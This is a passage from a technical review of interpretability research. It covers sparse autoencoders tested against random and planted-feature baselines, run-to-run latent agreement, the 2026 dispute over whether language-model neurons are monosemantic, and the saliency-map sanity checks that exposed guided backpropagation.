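The test may also be harder than the real problem because its features point in more similar directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's nearest neighbour typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, which makes the two easy to confuse. That similarity falls to about 0.09 among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the sizes of the SAEs and activations that Korznikov and colleagues used for the language model Gemma 2 2B. But the test is also easier in one way, because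 the planted features occur independently, while real concepts tend to occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that such correlations can make an SAE mix features together if the sparsity setting is wrong. In their smallest test, they planted five features at right angles to one another, with an average of two present at a time. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE that allowed an average of two active latents recovered all five. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution but allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the first feature.

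Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can mix features together because a wrong dictionary can reconstruct better than the right one. In a test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only five active latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one they built from the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. If "doctor" and "hospital" usually occur together and the SAE can use only one latent, a latent that mixes the two reconstructs better than a latent for either one alone. Features that rarely occur together also mix, but with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative amount of Harry Potter.

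Too many active latents also caused mixing but left many latents correct, while too few damaged every latent. Correcting the setting during training did not fully repair an SAE that had started too sparse.

One proposed way to find the right sparsity setting is to measure how similar the latents' directions are to one another, since latents that mix concepts are more alike. In artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true setting. By that measure, most SAEs in common use are too sparse. The method assumes that the model's concepts are separate directions and that a definite number of them are present at a time. If a concept is a curve instead, there are no "true" latents for any setting to recover.

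Planted-feature tests also provide the best evidence for SAEs. When the data consist of separate directions, some designs, including TopK, find them almost perfectly, starting from random weights and without labels. This doesn't establish that TopK finds features rather than imposing them in real models. The next experiments show that it has no clear advantage there over partly random SAEs.

### When random parts score almost as well

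In their second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while preventing part of each SAE from learning. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, crippling it should lower them a lot. They used three kinds of crippled SAE:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, so only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
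- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights and learns only the thresholds and the directions.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active latents. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing swaps latent activations between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change one fact about Paris, such as its country, but not others, such as its language.

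| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. Most of the evidence comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which comes close to the trained SAE on variance explained, equals it on causal editing, and scores 0.88 to the trained SAE's 0.90 on a test of automatic labels. The probing score the paper highlights, 0.69, comes from the frozen decoder.

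The fully frozen versions are clearly worse. The frozen decoder reached 57% partly because the researchers drew its random directions to match the overall spread of the model's activations. With directions drawn uniformly at random, it explained 43%. The gap in causal editing scores is also larger than it looks. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. One frozen SAE that explained none of the variance in Llama scored 0.485. The frozen decoder's margin over 0.5 is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. In Llama and in a later layer of Gemma, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly separate good SAEs from bad ones there.

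"Soft-frozen" also allows more learning than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees and can have a cosine of 0.6 with something learned from the data, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has essentially no chance of lying within the allowed range of a given meaningful direction, but partial alignment may be enough for reconstruction and editing. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the learned component to at most 0.31, causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and variance explained fell to 69%.

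Across both models and all versions, with three training runs each, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Learning clearly improves SAEs, but the improvement in probing is worryingly small. Korznikov and colleagues think that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

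The label scores depend on which inputs activate a latent, and the encoder determines that. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so its latents can respond to sensible things even if their directions are nearly random. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for labels. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, though that is still a lot for random weights. People also found patterns in the sentences that most activated random mixtures of neurons in BERT.

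Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and in another they used the model as it was before training. None of these versions can predict text. As another control, they kept the trained model but replaced every token with fresh random noise, so that a word looked different each time it appeared.

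They trained an SAE on each version and had a language model describe 100 of its latents. In the main test, a language model saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether these were the tokens that activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest Pythia model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores across the layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher. Heap and colleagues note that this fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones.

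The noise control helps explain what the SAEs had found. Random weights still turn the same word into similar activations each time, and the SAE can detect that similarity. In the randomised models, latents tended to respond to one token or a few, even in later layers. In the trained model, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. A latent that responds only to the word "lion" is easy to describe and gets a high score, whether or not the model has learned anything about lions.

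Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the clean latents and don't choose between them. The first is that language is already sparse, because any passage involves only a few of the many possible words and topics, and random layers preserve this sparsity. If the input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions. The second is that random layers make their inputs sparser. They found some support for the second explanation when they passed word vectors through a small random network and SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with less activity than the inputs.

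On either explanation, the word categories found by the SAE are real structure in the text, but it would be a mistake to credit the model with having learned them. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction. They claim only that average label scores can't show whether SAEs on trained models find anything more.

### Different runs, different latents

If an SAE finds features that are already in the model, training it again should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of one SAE one-to-one with those of another to maximize overall similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a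 cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on a small Pythia model. Even when they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart among the other eight. The similarity scores clustered around one high value and one low value, so a cutoff for counting latents as shared is easier to defend than a cutoff for most selectivity scores.

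The unshared latents were harder to describe on average, but some had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

The problem is worse for some designs than others. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. So TopK, the most reliable design in the planted-feature test, is among the less repeatable on real models. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

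Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable account of sparse autoencoders. They found that the latents that recur across runs account for most of an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable latents contribute little individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. They also lie within subspaces that do recur, so different runs seem to find the same region of activation space and divide it differently.

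Bhalla and colleagues expect low overlap between SAEs if concepts are continuous, because different SAEs can tile the same curve in equally good ways. But a circle alone couldn't explain the low overlap. If two SAEs each place at least four evenly spaced latents on a circle, every latent in one is within 45 degrees of a latent in the other, and a cosine of 0.707 still counts as shared. Continuous concepts could explain the low overlap only if they form shapes with more dimensions, where there is more room to divide the same region differently.

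Another cause may be that latents don't move far from where they start. Korznikov and colleagues found that one SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training and 86% at the end, while most of its directions had barely changed from their random starting points. If the loss is already low that early, further training is unlikely to move two differently initialised SAEs towards the same directions.

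More training data helps, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same test for shared latents as Paulo and Belrose.

| Training tokens | Latents shared with the reference, ReLU | Latents shared with the reference, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
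| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

For Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, and label scores sometimes fell as the data increased. An SAE can therefore do well on the usual measures with almost none of the same latents as the reference. In one matched pair with a similarity around 0.5, one latent responded to medical topics such as cancer and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

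This study doesn't measure how much two SAEs with different random starting weights would agree, even when trained on 500 million tokens each. In two of its three published examples, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, out of at least 16,000. That would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different starting weights would probably overlap less.

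### Editing the model

The main remaining defence of SAEs is that people can use their latents to change or diagnose what a model does. Bhalla and colleagues mention SAEs that helped debug deployed models and identify candidate biomarkers in a model of gene regulation. Earlier examples in language models include the latent that stopped Llama from mentioning bananas and the mislabelled "coffee" latent that made it avoid "coffin". A latent with such specific effects is connected to something in the model.

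An effect doesn't validate a category's boundaries, though. On the clock face, strengthening the 2 p.m. latent might well make a model talk about 2 p.m., but strengthening a direction for 2.20 p.m. would have a similar effect, even if no SAE had produced a latent for it. The experiment would show that the model represents the time of day, but not that it has a separate category for 2 p.m.

Edits can fail for the same reason. If the hand points to 8 p.m. and someone adds the 2 p.m. direction at full strength, the result points to 5 p.m. and is 1.41 times too long, so it no longer lies on the circle. If the hand points to 2 a.m., the two cancel and the result doesn't represent any time. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why changing a single latent often works poorly.

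They propose interpreting groups of latents instead of individual ones. Their method looks for latents that tend to be active together, or pairs in which one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Without labels, it grouped the latents for temperature, for colours and for political bias in Llama, and found an unexpected group that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They consider the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

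## Are language-model neurons clean, or do the cutoffs make them look so?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a language model's own neurons seemed too polysemantic to study directly. In October and November 2026, several groups argued that most of these neurons are readable. Critics replied that some of the apparent tidiness comes from how the groups measured it.

The dispute began with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and earlier helped make the case that neurons are polysemantic. In 2023, an automated labelling project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He now estimates, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neuron poles (each neuron has two, one for positive activation and one for negative) have one main job, about 7% have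 two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A note to the essay explains that the share of neurons with one job, put at 90%, depends on the cutoff for weak activations, the layer, and what the auditor counts as "one thing". A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations in small samples and found that about 97% of the neurons were what he calls non-arbitrary mixtures. The stricter cutoff may not explain the higher figure, because the 90% with one job and the 7% with two related jobs also add up to 97%. He advises against relying too heavily on any single score.

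Four operations could make neurons look cleaner than they are: treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, ignoring weak activations, recording a neuron only on the tokens the model sends to it, and counting related meanings as one.

### Two signs, two inputs

Splitting by sign has the best justification, which comes from how neurons in current language models work. Most of these models use gated neurons, which compute

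activation = SiLU(g) · u

Here g (the gate) and u are different weighted sums of the same inputs, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. Four invented examples show how the gate works.

| g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

With the gate open (g well above zero), SiLU(g) is almost equal to g, so the activation is close to

g · u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

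A large positive activation therefore requires a large sum u + g, and a large negative one requires a large difference u − g. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that the sum and the difference correspond to two input directions that are roughly at right angles. This happens whenever the weights for g and u have about the same length. The two signs can therefore have unrelated causes. They also have opposite effects, because a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running total that later layers read.

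An analyst who split each neuron's range into five parts would also find cleaner parts, but unlike the boundary at zero, which is part of the network, those boundaries would have no basis in the formula.

The split does change what the headline means. "90% of poles have one main job" doesn't imply that 90% of neurons do, because a neuron with one job at each pole has two jobs. Some neurons effectively have a single pole, because their gate opens only for one sign. In others, the two poles are opposite ends of one scale. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a summary of the essay in the Chinese technology press, reports that Cammarata now reads it as a detector of V shapes whose negative pole is round shapes. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so that negative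 pole exists only in the pre-activation and never reaches later layers, though it can still help a researcher work out what the neuron measures.

### How many activations does the model need?

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested whether weak activations matter by removing them from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

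The test measures damage to the model, so it gives a reason to ignore weak activations that doesn't depend on how easy they are to label. But the loss is an average over tokens, and an average can hide concentrated damage, as it did for the bed-detecting unit in AlexNet. Suppose the loss is 2.0, meaning that the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token averages −2.0. A 2.9% rise brings the loss to 2.058. If the damage is spread evenly, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6%, which would be hard to notice, but if it is all concentrated in one token in a hundred, the probability of each of those tokens falls by a factor of about 330.

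Reasoning may be one such case. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which suggests that the simple cut harms reasoning more than the average loss indicates. If "double-negative" means that g and u are both negative, these activations are small, like those in the last row of the table, and a rule based on strength would remove most of them.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai, a group that posts on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on 23 open models. The group held the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The table covers the dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons on every token.

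| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share of neurons needed for each token falls with model size in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rises because larger models have many more neurons. The largest Gemma needs about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers for every token, which is too many for anyone to read through, however clear each one is.

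The rising count weakens the claim that the whole computation is small enough to follow, but it has little bearing on whether each neuron has a single function. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages large models, because they start with a lower loss and the same percentage rise allows them a smaller absolute increase. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 from a loss of 3.0 but only 0.058 from a loss of 2.0.

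The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept also excludes the shared expert, which is always on in each layer alongside the experts that the router picks. They left it untouched, and inneratom-ai calculates that counting it raises the share kept to about 18%. When all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss. That is still a small minority, and smaller than in any of the Gemma 3 models.

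### A hundred neurons or a hundred thousand

These counts seem to conflict with a result from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to score each neuron's influence on the verb form, kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average activation, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference between verb forms almost perfectly.

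Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. The 200 neurons only have to carry the difference between "is" and "are", because setting the rest to their averages preserves what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The loss test instead sets neurons to zero and requires the model to predict every kind of token nearly as well as before.

Arora and colleagues also show that a method can make neurons look messier than they are. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE latents used the neuron layer's output, where the neurons' activations have already been mixed together. Recording the activations before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Together with a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, this closed the gap between neurons and latents. So part of the earlier evidence that neurons were a poor unit of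 analysis came from measuring them in the wrong place.

The cutoff also made the comparison unfair. The LessWrong post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* noted that its learned features had a bias, almost always negative, followed by a ReLU. This removes weak activations, while the neurons kept theirs. The post therefore proposed testing neurons and random directions with the same kind of cutoff.

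Shabalin and Piotrowski made this kind of comparison with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to predict a neuron layer's output from its input. Their automated test measured how easily a judge could tell a unit's activating examples from others. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder latents on the strongest activations, but the neurons' scores dropped noticeably when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Many of the latents were close copies of single neurons, but in one layer the typical copy was active only about a third as often as its neuron. Much of these latents' advantage over neurons could come from a higher cutoff.

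### A cutoff for the model and a cutoff for the reader

A researcher can ignore weak activations either because the model barely needs them or because the strong ones are easier to read. The loss test supports only the first reason, and only for the rule the researchers applied.

That rule ranks neurons against one another on each token, while labels usually come from ranking one neuron's activations across many tokens. Suppose neuron P often reaches 50 and neuron Q never exceeds 2. On a token where P is at 5 and Q is at 2, the loss test would keep P and might drop Q, even though 5 is low for P and 2 is Q's maximum. A label for P based on activations near 50 may not describe what P does at 5. The model can therefore do well without the weakest activations in each layer and still depend on activations that weren't used to write the labels.

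In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the two cutoffs roughly agree. They report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their own 97th percentile or below their 3rd. Those two ranges contain 6% of a neuron's activations, close to the 7.8% that the loss test kept. Tigges and colleagues also tested descriptions by using them to simulate a neuron token by token in these ranges. The simulations repaired 73% as much of the damage from ablating the neuron as the best possible simulation could. This result is much better evidence than a plausible label, because a description that missed half of a neuron's strong activations would fail the test.

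In dense models the cutoffs are further apart. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 neurons per layer, which is 0.6% of the 10,240 available in Gemma 3 4B. At the shares inneratom-ai measured for Gemma 3, the same layer would need at least 2,200. Keeping only about 64 seriously damages the model if nothing else is changed. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear correction, the predictions came closer to the original model's than a transcoder's did. The strongest few dozen neurons therefore carry a lot of the information the model uses, but a newly trained component is needed to make up for the rest.

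### Neurons behind a router

In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron processes only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. This can make it look selective even if it isn't. Suppose 1% of all tokens are about chess, but 80% of the tokens sent to one expert are. If a neuron in that expert responded at random, about 80% of its strongest activations would be on chess tokens, and an analyst reading the top examples would probably call it a chess neuron.

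inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective, in the sense that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, they then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar items together and knows nothing about the experts. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens, and another reasonable way of sorting them would produce it too.

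The router is part of the model, just as the spike threshold is part of the brain cell. If the router sends an expert mostly chess text, the expert's neurons will respond mostly to chess while the model is running, and labeling them that way will give correct predictions. But the router causes most of this selectivity, so a claim about what a neuron itself computes requires comparing it with other neurons on the same tokens.

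The check doesn't yet apply to Goodfire's main result. inneratom-ai hasn't run it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. Conditioning on the router also can't explain Cammarata's 90%, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model and has no router.

### When do two meanings count as one job?

Merging related meanings is the hardest of the four operations to check, because relatedness depends on the judge. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from its first meaning into neighbouring ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

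But a chain with enough steps can connect almost anything. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers that extends to other yellow things, then to round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic, but if they knew the chain, they could say it has one main function with offshoots. An auditor who works out the chain afterwards could explain away nearly any mixture like this.

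Recordings made during training are better evidence that a neuron grew from one concept to a related one, because they could also show that it didn't. If the "iy" neuron grew this way, it should respond to "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata says this kind of growth holds up everywhere he has looked. A comparison with made-up chains between randomly chosen concepts would show how often a determined auditor can find a link where there is none.

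Tigges and colleagues reduce the role of judgement by grouping a neuron's activations by what they do. They trace which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later neurons it affected, then cluster activations with similar circuits into "modes". Two inputs that look unrelated can share a mode if the model processes them similarly. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

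Weighting modes by their effect has the same drawback as averaging the loss. One neuron in the study has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The rare mode contributes little to the total, but it could still be decisive in a sentence about a storm.

Clustering always produces some grouping, so the number of modes per neuron should be compared with a null model. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines that can serve as one. If activations along a random mixture of neurons also fell mostly into one mode, the small number of modes would reflect the clustering more than the neurons. This is a real possibility, because annotators found random mixtures of BERT's neurons as meaningful as single neurons.

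### Reading what a neuron writes

Another way to merge meanings is to ignore a neuron's inputs and look at its effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) read the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the running total. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

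Their leading example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An analyst who sorted the neuron's inputs by topic would find scripture and hacking and call it polysemantic, even though it promotes the same name in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

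The 1% is the share of cases in which a neuron writes more than one concept at the same moment. A neuron that responded to ten unrelated topics but wrote the same word each time would count as clean. The result concerns only the neurons' outputs, so it is compatible with the earlier finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

It also depends on the J-lens, the tool that translates vectors into words. The J-lens estimates how a change at one layer affects the model's output by averaging the effect over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy estimates that corrupt the average, and describe an improved version that mostly discards them. Such noise could hide a second concept or add a spurious one.

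Which description is more useful depends on the task. The "John" neuron would give false alarms on security manuals if used to detect religious text, but strengthening it would make the model say "John" more often. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs and tested them on safety tasks. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect these results if neurons are cleaner in what they write than in what they respond to.

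Neurons also seem to represent broader concepts than transcoder latents do. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neuron for a phrase separated text with the phrase from text without it with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. But in the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly, it was almost never responding to that phrase, while the chosen transcoder latent was doing so for 75.6% of phrases.

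### Which text?

All of these measurements also depend on the text that researchers run through the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should be judged by how well it works in unfamiliar situations, where a model is also most likely to misbehave. The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). These are fair tests, but the post doesn't report any results. The concern is worth taking seriously because the apparent meaning of BERT's neuron 221 changed with the collection of text.

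The choice of comparison text matters too. Using a description from Tigges and colleagues, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. It is easier to tell a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Utah. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how reliable a positive prediction is when the neuron rarely fires. If the neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, only about 2% of the passages it picks out will strongly activate the neuron.

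Their descriptions also passed a test that depends less on the corpus. A model used a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the description only fitted a coincidence in the corpus. But like other tests that use generated text, this one can't show whether the neuron also responds to something unrelated.

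### Specialised neurons without a reader's cutoff

Some of the best evidence that neurons are natural units comes from the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, which could have learned any set of directions. About two thirds of the way through the models, latents that closely match a single neuron accounted for between 38% and 83% of all latent activity. These latents were also the most repeatable. When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting weights, 78% of the latents that recurred in both transcoders matched a neuron in the smallest pair, and 48% did in the largest.

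This result is not very surprising, because the layer's output is a sum of its neurons' contributions, and a good imitation of the layer should recover them. It shows that neurons are real parts of the computation, but not that each has one meaning. In the same study, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons in one layer when translating the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder combined neurons into a cleaner "red" latent.

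Small networks can show whether training produces specialised neurons when the data contain separate groups. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) generated data from 25 well-separated clusters, each with its own rule for the correct answer. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on these data, without cluster labels. They called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along the directions that mattered for one cluster, with a cosine of at least 0.9. When they randomised the weights' directions, essentially no neurons met this threshold. They also measured how many specialised neurons had more than half of their total squared activation on inputs from their own cluster.

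| Type of neuron | Specialised, share of active neurons | Mostly active on own cluster, share of specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU (gated) | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 58% | 72% |

Training created this specialisation, since none appeared in the random baseline at the same cutoff, but the amount depended heavily on the network's nonlinearity. Multiplying the columns shows that, on the same data, 10% of active neurons pass both tests for ReLU and about 42% for ReGLU. The GELU network had the largest share of neurons with specialised weights, yet more than half of those neurons did not respond mainly to their own cluster. Natural text may also lack such well-separated clusters.

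The cutoff can also be part of the model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model trained with a TopK rule on its neurons, so later layers never receive the activations that the rule removes. An analyst can ignore those activations without losing anything, because the model has learned to work without them. The model's neurons scored 0.866 on an automated labelling test.

The paper also uses the model to trace how compression produces polysemantic neurons. Cammarata reports that in image networks, compression instead made neurons cover broader concepts. In the most extreme test that Leiphone describes, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it, and all ten were interpretable. One combined ten separate detectors for curves at different angles. Whether that neuron represents one broad concept or ten narrow ones depends on the same judgement about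 related meanings as the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to test with a labelling study.

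## Can a flexible analysis tool supply the structure it reports?

A cutoff only removes part of a neuron's activity, but some interpretability tools run their own nonlinear computations on what they take from the network. Those computations can produce the pattern that a researcher then attributes to the network. An early example is guided backpropagation, which is supposed to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on.

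### An extra ReLU

A researcher can find the pixels that matter for a class score, such as the score for "tabby cat", by calculating the score's gradient, which is how much the score would change per unit of change in each pixel. The calculation runs backwards through the network, and at each ReLU neuron the gradient passes through if the neuron's pre-activation was positive and becomes zero otherwise. The resulting map of gradients over the image usually looks like noise.

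Guided backpropagation also applies a ReLU to the gradient during the backward pass, setting it to zero wherever it is negative.

| Pre-activation | Gradient arriving from the layer above | Plain gradient passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The maps become crisp and easy to recognise, but *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) found that they barely depend on the class. For a photograph of a cat, the guided map looked almost the same whether the researchers computed it for the network's top class or for one picked at random. They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the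 guided map hardly changed.

Their explanation starts with a network that has random weights. A layer of filters looks at small patches of the image, and a weighted sum of the filters' outputs gives each class score. For any one patch, the forward ReLU silences the filters that point away from it, so the remaining filters point towards it on average. The gradient adds these filters together, each multiplied by its weight in the class score. About half of those weights are negative, so in the plain gradient the sum cancels to noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, and the filters add up to a copy of the patch. If all the weights follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation c, the average contribution of a filter is

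plain gradient: 0

guided backpropagation: (c/√(2π)) · (c/√(2π)) · ŷ = (c²/2π) · ŷ

where ŷ is the patch scaled to length 1. Together, the patches roughly reproduce the input image. The class makes no difference, because every class's weights have the same average once the negative ones are gone.

Small filters make an image easier to reproduce, because fewer of them are needed to reproduce a small patch. A random convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced the image better than a random network with 70,000 neurons that were each connected to the whole image. In a trained network, the convolutional layers block some patches, such as those without edges, so the map shows only part of the image. The map therefore contains some information about what the network has learned to filter out, but almost none about why it outputs one class rather than another.

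### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) exposed the problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the learned weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random ones, block by block from the output back to the input, and redrawing the maps at each of 17 stages. The plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer. The guided maps stayed the same even when no learned weights remained, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

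A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, although these networks had not learned what a zero looks like.

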